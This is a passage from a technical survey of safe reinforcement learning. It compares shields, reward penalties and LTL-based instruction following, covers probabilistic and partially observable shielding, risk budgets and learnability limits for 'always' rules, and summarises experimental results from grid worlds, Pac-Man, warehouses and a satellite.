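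If the designer has a model of the environment, software can look for conflicts before the agent starts. It combines an automaton for the task with the winning region and searches for a path of allowed actions that completes the task. The abstraction permits everything that can really happen, so if the model has no such path, the real environment has none either. The agent can then refuse the task and report which rule blocks it, much as Weld and Etzioni wanted their softbot to do. Finding a path is less conclusive, because the path may depend on behaviour that the abstraction permits but the real environment never shows.

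### Penalties in the reward

If a penalty in the reward replaces the shield, a new task can pay more than the penalty costs.

Suppose the penalty for a collision is 100 points, and a shortcut through a busy aisle carries a 1% risk of collision. The expected penalty for the shortcut is 0.01 × 100 = 1 point. If the training tasks gave at most half a point extra for speed, the best policy was to go the long way round. Now suppose an urgent task gives 2 points more for the quick route. After subtracting the expected penalty, the shortcut is still worth 1 point more, so the optimal policy takes it.

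In general, if the risky option earns d more points but violates the rule with probability p, and the penalty is C, taking the risk is optimal whenever d > pC. To rule it out, the designer must set C above d/p before knowing d or p. Discounting makes this harder. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 100 steps later counts for only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of its full value, so the expected penalty in the example would fall from 1 point to 0.37.

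If the penalty is enormous, the agent may do best by hardly moving. At a million points per collision, a one-in-a-million risk lowers the expected score by a whole point. Large penalties can also interfere with learning. In a test by Alshiekh and colleagues on a 9×9 grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, while a shielded agent and an unshielded agent with an ordinary penalty both did.

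Even a well-chosen penalty affects behaviour only through training. On an unfamiliar task, the policy has to extrapolate from the tasks where the penalty was applied, and nothing guarantees that it will do so correctly. Penalties make more sense for drawbacks that people want to trade off, such as lateness or tyre wear. A shield cannot weigh these because it can only allow or block an action.

### Rules inside the instruction

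The other alternative is to make the rule part of what the agent is told to do. If the task is "go to red, then to green" and the rule is "never touch blue", the complete instruction is

F(red ∧ F green) ∧ G ¬blue.

Researchers have trained policies to follow formulas like this, including formulas that did not occur in training. Safety is then one more thing the policy has learned to do, and no separate component blocks the action if the policy makes a mistake.

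In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) gave a neural network the formula as input and rewrote the formula after every step to contain only what the agent still had to do. For instance, when the agent reaches red, F(red ∧ F green) becomes F green. The rewritten formula serves as the agent's memory, much like the obligations in a safety automaton. The agent receives +1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false. They tested the method on sets of up to about 10³⁹ possible tasks.

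This reward works badly for standing rules. Once the agent has visited red and green, the instruction above reduces to G ¬blue. No finite number of steps can make this formula true, although a single visit to blue makes it false, so the agent never receives the +1. One remedy is to interpret formulas over finite episodes. Another is to write the prohibition as "not blue until the goal", as many of the test tasks in this literature do, but then it stops applying when the task ends, and a standing safety rule should still apply after that.

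León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2021), in *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This*, trained agents on more than 200,000 "until" instructions, such as avoiding grass until reaching an axe or a sword. An agent received +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a step that broke the condition and −0.05 for any other step. They stated that they were not aiming for strict safety guarantees. An agent that broke the condition could still count as successful if it obeyed the condition from then until it reached the goal.

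Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) pointed out in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* that a policy trained by LTL2Action must learn what the temporal operators mean. DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) avoids this by translating the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that accepts an infinite sequence if some run on it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. DeepLTL finds paths through the automaton that satisfy the task and gives the policy the sequence of conditions along one of them. The policy no longer has to interpret operators such as "until", but it still has to learn to meet the conditions and avoid violations.

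### GenZ-LTL

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, went further in treating safety separately from progress. Their method, GenZ-LTL, also builds a Büchi automaton, but it gives the policy only the current step. Each step is a reach-avoid subgoal, which consists of one condition to reach and a set of conditions to avoid on the way. Consider the instruction

(¬yellow U (blue ∧ F green)) ∧ G ¬magenta.

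The first subgoal is to reach blue while avoiding yellow and magenta. The second is to reach green while avoiding magenta. The standing rule, to avoid magenta, appears in the avoid set of every subgoal.

During training, the software draws random subgoals one at a time, and the policy never sees a complete formula. A long, unfamiliar instruction is therefore a series of familiar subgoals. GenZ-LTL can also simplify the agent's observations. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot moves among randomly placed colored regions and measures the distance to each color with lidar, a laser sensor. GenZ-LTL reduces these measurements to two sets, one for the region to reach and one for the nearest regions to avoid, so the policy doesn't have to learn separately how to avoid yellow and how to avoid magenta.

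The safety part of training uses a function h(s) that is positive when the state s violates the avoid condition, and zero or negative otherwise. For a policy π starting in s, Guo and colleagues define

V_h(s) = max over t of h(s_t),

the worst value of h anywhere along the run. An ordinary penalty is added to the rewards, so enough reward can cancel it. A maximum doesn't work that way, because one bad state makes V_h positive whatever happens in the rest of the run. The ideal objective is to keep V_h at or below zero from every starting state where some policy can do so, and to maximize reward within that limit. From any other state, the policy should make the violation as small as possible.

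The states where some policy can keep V_h at or below zero play the same role as the winning region of a shield. A shield's winning region comes from an exact computation on an abstraction, whereas GenZ-LTL has to estimate the safe states from experience. In practice, the algorithm gives the constraint a weight λ(s) for each state and raises the weight where the policy violates the constraint. This is effectively a penalty that adjusts during training. It removes the need to choose C by hand, but it doesn't prove that the finished policy is safe.

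GenZ-LTL did much better than earlier methods. On eight complex tasks in ZoneEnv, it succeeded in 97 to 100% of runs and violated the specification in at most 2%. DeepLTL succeeded in 78 to 97% and violated the specification in up to 12%.

A harder test used tasks that never end, with runs of 10,000 steps, ten times the training length. The comparison included DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL, an earlier method that uses a rule of thumb to choose a sequence of subgoals. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot entered a forbidden region.

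| Endless task in ZoneEnv | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep visiting blue and green; never enter yellow or magenta | 7% | 39% | 37% |
| Keep visiting blue, yellow and green; never enter magenta | 3% | 38% | 40% |
| Reach yellow and stay there; never enter the other colors | 3% | 13% | 14% |

On the first task, GenZ-LTL completed about 55 rounds of visits per run without a violation, against 30 for each of the other methods, so it did not avoid violations by moving less. In a simpler grid world with letters instead of colors, it had no violations, while DeepLTL had violation rates of 4 to 9%.

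Still, 3 to 7% is high for a rule that is supposed to always hold. If the risk per step is constant, a violation rate of 7% over 10,000 steps becomes 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52% over 100,000 steps, and 3% becomes 26%. A shield whose conditions hold has a violation rate of zero over any number of steps.

However, unlike a shield, the approach needs no model of how the robot moves. GenZ-LTL can also follow a rule that applies to only one task, such as "Stay out of the yellow area until you have been to the blue one", without further training. A shield would need a new computation for each such rule. Because the policy receives the prohibition as an input, it can plan a route around the forbidden area instead of running into a blocked action.

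GenZ-LTL can sometimes recover from impossible subgoals too. If the robot takes much longer than any subgoal took at the end of training, the software switches to another subgoal that would also advance the task. Guo and colleagues tested this with the instruction to avoid yellow until reaching either magenta or a spot both blue and green. The blue and green regions lay closer to the robot, so it usually tried them first, but none of them overlapped. The older methods got stuck, whereas GenZ-LTL switched to magenta. If no alternatives remain, it reports failure. This doesn't prove that the task was impossible, because an earlier choice may have led the robot into a dead end.

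### Successors in 2026

Dead ends are the main weakness of pursuing one subgoal at a time. Vaezipoor and colleagues had already illustrated the problem with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms contain a blue square, but the only red square is in one room and the only green square is in the other. An agent told to visit blue and then red has to choose the blue square in the room with the red one. A policy that considered only the next subgoal succeeded in half the tasks.

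Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in a later paper with the same title as the one by Giuri and colleagues, built a similar trap into ZoneEnv. When the robot first enters a purple region, all green regions disappear for the rest of the run. On the three tasks where this mattered, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49 to 65% of runs, while their own method, StructLTL, succeeded in 92 to 94%. StructLTL gives the policy the whole sequence of remaining subgoals, written as short logical formulas, and lets later subgoals influence how the policy pursues the current one.

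StructLTL also generalizes well to new combinations of conditions. In a simulated warehouse with crates and vases, Jackermeier and colleagues trained it on goals that combined at most two conditions, then tested it on goals that combined three, where it succeeded in 77 to 97% of runs. Its violation rates were generally lower than those of the older methods, although it went back to a fixed reward of −1 for breaking a condition. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) presents another way of describing tasks to the policy. It uses automata whose states carry structured information about the task. The software builds them as the run proceeds, which lets the method handle complex formulas on which earlier methods fail.

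SpecMAGIC extends GenZ-LTL to several robots. A central planner assigns subgoals to the robots, and learned policies carry them out. Guo and colleagues proved that every plan the planner returns satisfies the complete specification. With three robots and unfamiliar tasks, 83 to 96% of runs succeeded, but 4 to 10% violated the specification. These violations occur when the learned policies execute the plan, which the proof does not cover. Performance fell further with more robots than in training, because the space became more crowded and the robots' observations looked different.

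Like shields, all these methods need correct labels. Jackermeier and colleagues list their reliance on the true labels as a limitation. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such methods with 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm environments, also supplies the true propositions at every step. Some variants have moving regions, which test whether a policy can obey a formula in a changing environment, but not whether it would recognize a mechanic's legs under a car.

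### Using both

A designer can combine a shield with a policy that follows formulas. For the cart, the software could add the washing rule to every instruction and also keep a shield that enforces it. The policy would then be instructed to visit the wash before fetching the bread, and the shield would stop it from fetching the bread if it hadn't visited the wash.

The software would use the shield's memory to choose the right formula. If the automaton is in "contaminated" when an instruction arrives, the software adds both (¬food U washed) ∨ G ¬food and the standing rule to the task. If it is in "clean", the software adds only the standing rule. Without this step, a policy that builds a fresh automaton for each instruction would treat the cart as clean, and the shield would keep blocking the agent with nothing in the agent's input to explain why.

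The combination still needs an abstraction for the shield, so it loses GenZ-LTL's main practical advantage. But the abstraction only has to cover the few rules that must never be broken. The designer can leave preferences and rules for a single job to the policy, since an occasional violation of these does less harm.

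## Environments that are random, hidden or unknown

The abstraction behind a shield lists what can happen but not how likely it is, so the shield for the cart with unreliable brakes never let the cart start moving. If the designer knows how often the brakes fail, the shield can be based on those probabilities, but it then guarantees only a limit on the probability of a violation. Other parts of the guarantee weaken when the agent cannot observe the whole state or when nobody knows in advance how the environment behaves.

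### Comparing risks

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, treated the environment as random instead of hostile. For each state s, their method computes the lowest achievable risk r(s), which is the probability of violating the rule if the agent makes the safest choice at every step from s onwards. An unsafe state has r(s) = 1. For any other state,

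r(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The sum is the risk of action a, written val(a), and the lowest risk among the available actions is optval. The shield allows a exactly when

δ · val(a) ≤ optval.

The designer sets the threshold δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The shield never blocks the safest action, so the agent always has an action available.

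Suppose the cart is in cell 3 at speed 1, and its brakes fail 10% of the time, leaving its speed unchanged. If the agent brakes and the brakes fail, the cart rolls into cell 4, where the agent can brake again. Only a second failure sends the cart over the cliff, so the risk of braking in cell 3 is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the agent holds the speed instead, the cart moves to cell 4, where a single brake failure sends it over the cliff, so the risk is 0.1. If the agent accelerates, the cart goes over the cliff immediately.

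| Action in (3, 1) | Risk | Allowed if | Strict shield, δ = 0.5 | Loose shield, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.01 | always | yes | yes |
| Hold | 0.1 | δ ≤ 0.1 | no | yes |
| Accelerate | 1 | δ ≤ 0.01 | no | no |

These risks assume that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, but the loose shield doesn't make it do so. Suppose the agent holds its speed and reaches cell 4. Braking now has a risk of 0.1 and holding has a risk of 1. Since 0.05 × 1 is less than 0.1, the shield allows the agent to hold again, which sends the cart over the cliff. Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation likely. They considered a stricter rule that allows an action only if its risk is below a fixed limit even when the agent makes the worst later choices. This rule would block every action for the cart, because the worst later choice is always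 to drive off the edge.

The relative threshold can also be too strict. A parked cart can stay parked at no risk, so optval is 0 and the shield blocks every action with any risk, for any δ above 0. Starting to move from cell 0 would lead to a crash only if the brakes failed four times in a row, a probability of one in 10,000, but the shield still blocks it.

A limited look-ahead avoids this problem. Jansen and colleagues counted only violations within the next 10 steps, because the probability of an eventual violation is often 1 over unlimited time and because errors in the model accumulate. If the cart's shield looked four steps ahead, it would treat the start from cell 0 as free of risk. The computed risks cover only the steps within the look-ahead, and in Pac-Man, ten steps were too few to keep the player from being encircled by three or four ghosts.

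### Keeping a risk budget

A limit on the risk of each task is not a limit on the total risk of an agent that keeps working. If each task has a risk of up to 0.1% and the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 tasks can reach

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep the total risk below 1%, the designer would have to limit the risk per task to about one in 100,000, and the total would still grow if the agent did more tasks.

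Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, noted that the method of Jansen and colleagues gives no formal guarantee for the resulting policy. Their own shield adds a number to the state, called the safety level, which is the largest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. It starts at the total that the designer accepts. When the agent picks an action, it also assigns a level to each possible next state, under two conditions:

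- The average of the new levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current level.
- No state may receive a level below its lowest achievable risk.

Suppose the cart is again in cell 3 at speed 1, with a level of 0.1. The agent may hold its speed, but this uses up the whole allowance. In cell 4 the level is 0.1, which is only enough for braking, so the shield blocks the second hold that sent the cart over the cliff before. With a level of 0.05, the shield blocks even the first hold. A parked cart in cell 0 with a level of 0.001 may start moving, because starting needs a level of only 0.0001.

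The total stays within the limit because the expected level never rises and an unsafe state always has level 1. If the level starts at 0.1, the agent reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 0.1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved this for policies that depend only on the current state and level, but the reasoning also applies to a policy that changes with each instruction.

The guarantee covers a series of tasks only if the level carries over from one task to the next, like the memory of the cart that needed washing. If the software resets the level for each instruction, every task gets a new budget and the risks add up as before. Carrying the level over may eventually restrict the agent to the safest actions, so a parked cart would have to stay parked.

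### Not knowing the current state

The shields above look up the agent's current state, but sensors often leave it unclear. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) used a shield that tracks every state the agent might be in, a set they call the belief support. After each action and observation, the shield finds all the states the action could have led to from any state in the previous set, then removes those that could not have produced the observation.

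Suppose the cart with reliable brakes has a sensor that reports its exact speed but, for position, only whether it has reached cell 3. The cart is moving at speed 1 and might be in cell 1 or cell 2. Accelerating would be safe from cell 1 but not from cell 2, so the shield blocks it. If the agent holds its speed instead, the cart moves to cell 2 or cell 3, and the next reading shows which.

A set of states can be losing even if each state in it is winning. Suppose a cart is rolling towards a junction too fast to stop, and one of the two branches is blocked. An agent that knew which branch was blocked could take the other, but an agent that didn't know couldn't be sure either turn was safe. Carr and colleagues therefore used a winning region made up of sets of states. Their shield allows an action only if every set that could result from it is winning, so it would slow the cart down before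 the junction.

This shield doesn't need probabilities, because the rule has to hold in every possible case. If the rule only forbids certain states, the model may include transitions that never occur in reality, as an ordinary abstraction may. Carr and colleagues also covered rules that require the agent to reach a goal. For these, the model must contain exactly the possible transitions, since an extra one might add a false route to the goal. The policy must also keep trying every allowed action, because the shield can't push the agent towards the goal.

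Tracking the set of possible states can help with an unreliable camera if the designer knows how it fails. Suppose the model allows for the camera missing a mechanic lying under a car. When the camera detects nobody, the set still includes states in which a person is nearby. The robot won't run over the mechanic, but it may be unable to move in the garage at all, because the shield treats a one-in-a-million chance of a miss the same as a fifty-fifty chance.

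The number of sets grows quickly with the number of states. The cart's 15 states form 32,767 nonempty sets, and 40 states form more than a trillion. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps the computation manageable by using smaller sub-shields that limit the size of the sets. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) presents a practical method for computing policies under partial observability for any LTL formula, including liveness properties, but the method still needs a model of the environment.

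### Estimating unknown quantities

Sometimes the designer knows the form of the equations but not all the numbers in them. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets an expert prove once that a controller is safe whenever the unknown numbers lie within certain bounds. Because the bounds are variables in the proof, the software can tighten them as the agent takes measurements, and the shield then allows more actions without a new proof.

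One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. If the controller commands an acceleration u, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. Let B be the strongest braking the controller can command. The shield can then count on a braking rate of only θ_min·B − φ_max, where θ_min is a lower bound on θ and φ_max is an upper bound on φ. From speed v, the train needs a stopping distance of

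v² / (2(θ_min·B − φ_max)).

For instance, at 20 metres per second with B = 1, the initial bounds θ_min = 0.5 and φ_max = 0.1 give a stopping distance of 500 metres. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, the distance falls to about 235 metres, so the train can keep its speed for longer.

Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small probability of being wrong. The software adds up these probabilities and skips any update that would push the total over a set limit, such as one in a million. It also has to prevent cherry-picking. Suppose an agent computes 20 bounds from independent measurements, each with a 1% chance of being too optimistic, and keeps only the tightest. That bound is too optimistic if any of the 20 is, which happens about 18% of the time. Feng and colleagues therefore make the agent choose which measurements to use without seeing their values, and don't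 let it reuse a measurement at a later step.

From the first step, while the bounds are still wide, the probability of a violation is guaranteed to stay within the budget as long as the equations have the right form and the noise has the assumed distribution. A new load can make the old bounds wrong, as with the cart full of bricks, so the software has to return to the wide initial bounds whenever the load changes.

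### Looking ahead in a learned model

If nobody can write down the environment's equations, the agent can learn a model from experience. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) trained a neural network to predict what would happen next and whether it would violate the rule. Before each action, the method, called latent shielding, simulates several possible futures. In a small grid world, it simulated 20 futures of two steps each. It blocks the action if too many of these futures contain a violation. If every alternative also looks unsafe, the agent takes a random action.

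Latent shielding has no formal guarantee because its predictions may be wrong. The agent also has to violate the rule during training to learn what a violation looks like. He et al. left the shield off at first because an untrained network might label every state unsafe and prevent the agent from exploring.

A short look-ahead can also miss a danger that is already unavoidable. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot stepping onto a conveyor belt that ends in a vat of acid. Simulating more steps would reveal the acid, but prediction errors build up over long simulations. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore add a safety critic, a second learned estimate that covers violations after the simulation ends.

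They also worked out when the simulated futures can be trusted. Suppose the learned model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε/n in every state, measured by the largest error for any set of next states. Then

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

simulated futures are enough to estimate the probability of n safe steps to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ (δ is no longer the shield's threshold here). For an error of 5 percentage points and 99% confidence, this takes about 4,200 simulations.

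Learning an accurate enough model is much harder. For a look-ahead of 10 steps with the same error and confidence, the model's probabilities may be off by at most 0.005 at each step. In an environment with only 15 states and three actions, Goodall and Belardinelli's bound requires about 82 million trials of each action in a given state. The bound is conservative, and far fewer trials may be enough in practice, but nobody can count visits this way when the states are camera images.

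*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines learned models with a risk budget. The agent learns a task policy and a backup policy trained only to avoid violations. At step t, the shield accepts the task policy's action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below a limit ε_t. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The limits for all steps add up to at most ε, and Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the total risk stays within ε for any task policy, provided the backup policy is safe enough from the start.

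The total risk budget ε can cover unlimited time if the limit at each step, ε_t, shrinks quickly enough. One suggested choice is ε_t = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²). With a total budget of 1%, this allows a risk of about 0.6% at the first step but only about 0.00006% at the hundredth. Dividing the budget evenly over a fixed number of steps is simpler but usually too cautious.

How much of this guarantee remains depends on how the shield obtains the risks:

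- If it knows the transition probabilities, it can compute the risks exactly, and the guarantee holds from the start of training.
- If it estimates the probabilities by counting, the guarantee holds with high confidence once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. This includes the dangerous actions, so the agent needs a simulator or some other harmless way to try them.
- If it learns the risks directly without a model, the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited training.

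The last two cases also assume that any excessive risk shows up within a known number of steps. For example, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop will soon hit it. *ProSh* (2025), an earlier method that learns risks without a model, has a guarantee that depends on how accurately the agent has learned the risks. Its theory focuses on environments without randomness.

### Why experience cannot certify "always"

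Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, studied when a learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with high confidence, after a number of trials that doesn't depend on unknown probabilities. They proved that this is possible in every environment only for formulas whose truth is always decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "p holds now and at the next step". No algorithm can provide this guarantee for G ¬q, which means "never reach q".

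The proof uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in state g and chooses between two actions. One action leads to a permanently safe state with a small probability p, and the other leads to the forbidden state q with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays in g. The environments differ only in which action is dangerous. An agent that always picks the safe action never reaches q, while one that always picks the dangerous action eventually reaches it with probability 1.

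Until the agent leaves g, it has no evidence about which environment it is in. The probability that it is still in g after N trials is at least (1 − p)^N. To find the right action with confidence 1 − δ, an algorithm therefore needs at least

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

trials. For 95% confidence, this is about 2,300 trials if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and could be smaller still, no fixed number of trials is enough. This remains true even if the algorithm can try any action in any state as often as it likes.

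A long record of safe operation has the same weakness. By the same kind of bound as for the 100 test tasks, a million steps without a violation do not rule out a risk of three in a million per step. At that risk, the next million steps would have about a 95% chance of containing a violation.

One response is to use a finite horizon. Over 1,000 steps, a danger with a probability of one in a million per step adds about 0.1 percentage points to the risk, so an algorithm that overlooks it is still nearly optimal. Yang and colleagues showed that all finite-horizon rules are learnable. Such a rule may be enough for a robot with a known service life, although the number of trials required grows with the horizon.

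Discounting has a similar effect without setting a fixed end. In one variant of LTL, the period that "always" covers ends at random, for example with a probability of one in a thousand at each step. Yang and colleagues conjectured, by analogy with discounted rewards, that some relaxed forms of LTL are learnable. But a discounted rule gives less weight to later violations, even though a collision in the robot's tenth year does as much harm as one in its first.

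The original rule can still work if the designer has some prior knowledge. Suppose the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least one in a thousand. If an action has not led to q in 6,900 trials from the same state, it almost certainly can't, because the chance of missing a possible transition in that many trials is at most about 0.1%. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) points out that such minimum probabilities are usually unknown. For the goal of reaching a certain state, it offers a weaker guarantee that the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies, but this guarantee gives the designer no way to know when that has happened.

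The impossibility result does not apply to an ordinary shield, because the designer supplies the shield's abstraction instead of learning it from trials. The cart's designer knows that a parked cart stays where it is, so the shield can prevent it from ever going over the cliff by keeping it parked, even if nobody has measured the brakes. To let the cart move safely, the designer must also know something about the brakes.

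## What experiments with shielded learning have found

If a shield's abstraction is right, the proof already rules out violations, so experiments are more useful for questions the proof leaves open, such as whether a shield slows learning and whether the agent itself becomes safer. Researchers have run most of these experiments in small simulated worlds, and the results conflict on whether the agent itself becomes safer.

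### Games and grid worlds

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and their water tank. In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit colored regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or, in the larger world, another robot. In the smaller world, the robot was also not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The car had to drive around a block, and its shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. In Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but it was not allowed to surface while it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board.

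No shielded agent broke a rule, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded agents learned faster with the car and the water tank, and they tended to learn faster in the grid worlds. The shield did not change the score in Seaquest.

The way the shield was attached also affected performance. In the larger grid world, the only agent that found the best route submitted a ranked list of three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones. Agents that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on a worse route but were just as safe.

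Jansen and colleagues moved on to opponents that behave randomly. They built models of how Pac-Man's ghosts move by watching them in small mazes, then used the models to compute shields for larger ones. Their results cover the first 300 games of training. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the player won 84% of games with a shield and 4% without. With two ghosts the figures were 40% and 4%, and with three they were 7% and 1%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the player won no games with or without a shield, but the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340. That shield took more than five hours of computing time.

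In the second test, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without colliding with other forklifts. Without a shield, it finished the job in 16% of runs. A shield that covered only the two crossings nearest the exit raised this to 31%, and one that covered eight raised it to 71%. Covering more than eight had little further effect, because most of the danger was in the crowded area near the exit. The learners were simple and their training was short, so the tests don't show how a well-trained unshielded agent would compare.

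In 2026, Pranger and Könighofer tested shielded learning in extended versions of MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds. In one world, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping sideways. They compared shields with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% against no shield, with five training runs each. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

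In the other world, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The shield allowed only actions that kept the agent safe whatever the opponent did. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, because the shield handled avoidance and the agent only had to learn the route. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low.

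### Continuous movement and learned models

Robots move continuously rather than from cell to cell, and they don't have an exact model of their surroundings. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested shields on groups of up to 12 simulated agents that move continuously and need some distance to brake. Each shield checks only a few steps ahead, and when agents come close to each other, their shields merge.

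The shields prevented all collisions when they had a correct model of the movement. With 12 agents, a comparison group without shields, trained only with penalties for collisions, averaged 38 collisions per test in one task and 44 in the other. The shielded agents also earned slightly more reward. However, agents with a different safety filter, based on hand-written equations called control barrier functions, also had no collisions and earned similar rewards.

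Xiao and colleagues then replaced the correct model with a neural network trained on the agents' own experience. The share of steps without a collision stayed above 90%, which was better than with penalties alone but far from a guarantee, since even one collision in every twenty steps would be a constant problem. The network may not be the only cause of the collisions, because the agents in this test also had no brake action, which limits how much a shield can help.

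Agents never crashed with the adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues, which start from the correct equations. Unshielded agents crashed during training and, in all but one environment, afterwards too. When Feng and colleagues stopped the shield from using new measurements to tighten its bounds, the agents stayed safe but performed worse in every example. Some agents learned to gather information first, because the shield allowed more actions when it had better measurements.

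Two papers from 2026 deal with shields that start with less knowledge. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimated a range for each transition probability from samples and built the shield for the worst values in those ranges. The agents stayed safe in environments whose probabilities were unknown at the start, and their rewards improved with more samples. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that updates its model every 1,000 training episodes. Its benchmark is an "oracle" shield computed from the true model. Comparing the two separates the effect of shielding from the effect of not knowing the environment.

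### A spacecraft with changing targets

A 2024 study of a satellite comes closest to the arrangement in which one safety rule serves many tasks. Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, wrote the safety specification and the task specification as separate LTL formulas. The safety rule was

G ¬(low power ∨ wheels too fast).

Reed and colleagues used the same safety rule for two satellite tasks. The battery must never fall below 20%, and the reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by spinning, must never exceed 80% of their top speed. The first task was to photograph a single fixed target on Earth. The second was to take at least five photographs while alternating between two imaging modes, with a random orbit and random targets in each run. They tested shields only on the second task.

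A small table can't capture a satellite's behaviour exactly, so researchers estimated an approximate one. They grouped the combinations of rotation rate, wheel speed and battery charge into 100 states and ran a physics simulator 10,000 times for each pair of state and action. A worst-case shield built on this model never found a safe action, much like the shield for the cart with unreliable brakes, so they used probabilistic shields with a risk limit of 5%.

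The table shows their results for one of three shield designs, which all performed about equally well. Each row covers 1,000 simulated runs of 90 actions. "Safety in the reward" means that the agent lost reward during training when it broke the safety rule.

| Training | Shield in use | Task completed | Rule violated | Actions replaced in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | no | 92.7% | 55.3% | – |
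| No shield, safety in the reward | no | 90.9% | 11.7% | – |
| No shield | yes | 82.0% | 0.6% | 13 |
| No shield, safety in the reward | yes | 86.2% | 0.9% | 4 |
| Shield | yes | 61.6% | 1.0% | 41 |
| Shield, safety in the reward | yes | 72.6% | 1.2% | 47 |

The shield nearly eliminated violations for every policy. It also prevented all losses of the spacecraft, which had happened in 10.9% of runs with the first policy without the shield. These results are much better than the formal guarantee, since a risk of 5% per action would allow violations in up to 1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 99% of runs over 90 actions.

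Reed and colleagues did not report the safe success rate, but their figures put limits on it. With the first policy and no shield, 55.3% of runs broke the rule, so at most 44.7% were both safe and successful. With the policy whose reward included safety, the safe success rate was between 79% and 88% without a shield and between 85% and 86% with one. The shield made that policy much safer, but because these ranges overlap, it may not have increased the number of tasks done safely.

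Policies trained with the shield active completed the fewest tasks, and the shield had to replace about half of their actions even in successful runs. The best results came from training without a shield, using a reward that included safety, and adding the shield afterwards. This is possible for a satellite because the training happens in a simulator, where a flat battery does no damage.

### How shields affect learning

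A shield can speed up learning by keeping the agent going long enough to find a reward. Carr and colleagues measured this on six grid tasks in which the agent can't observe everything. In one of them, a maze with traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average. The shielded agent therefore received a reward in nearly every attempt, even before it had learned anything.

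In another task, the agent had to cross a grid while keeping away from patrolling robots. The unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner that the robots couldn't reach and never went to the goal. Its average reward was −100, when 991 was possible.

Shielding helped little where danger was rare or the goal was hard to find. In a task where the agent had to escape from a faster robot, an agent moving at random reached the exit in about 1% of attempts without a shield and 8% with one. The shield seldom had to block anything, so training with it improved the result only slightly.

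A shield can also lower performance when time is short. In a refuelling task, a rover had to cross the grid without running out of energy, and the shield made it turn back to recharge whenever it might not reach a station. When attempts were very short, the unshielded rover did better because it risked running out of energy and often reached the goal in under 13 steps. This advantage disappeared with longer attempts. An agent that receives instructions with tight deadlines could face the same trade-off.

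A shield that is too cautious can cancel almost all the benefit of training. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares two shields for agents that act on partial information. With the more conservative shield, trained policies did only slightly better than random movement, because the shield restricted their movement so much.

### Whether the agent learns to be safe

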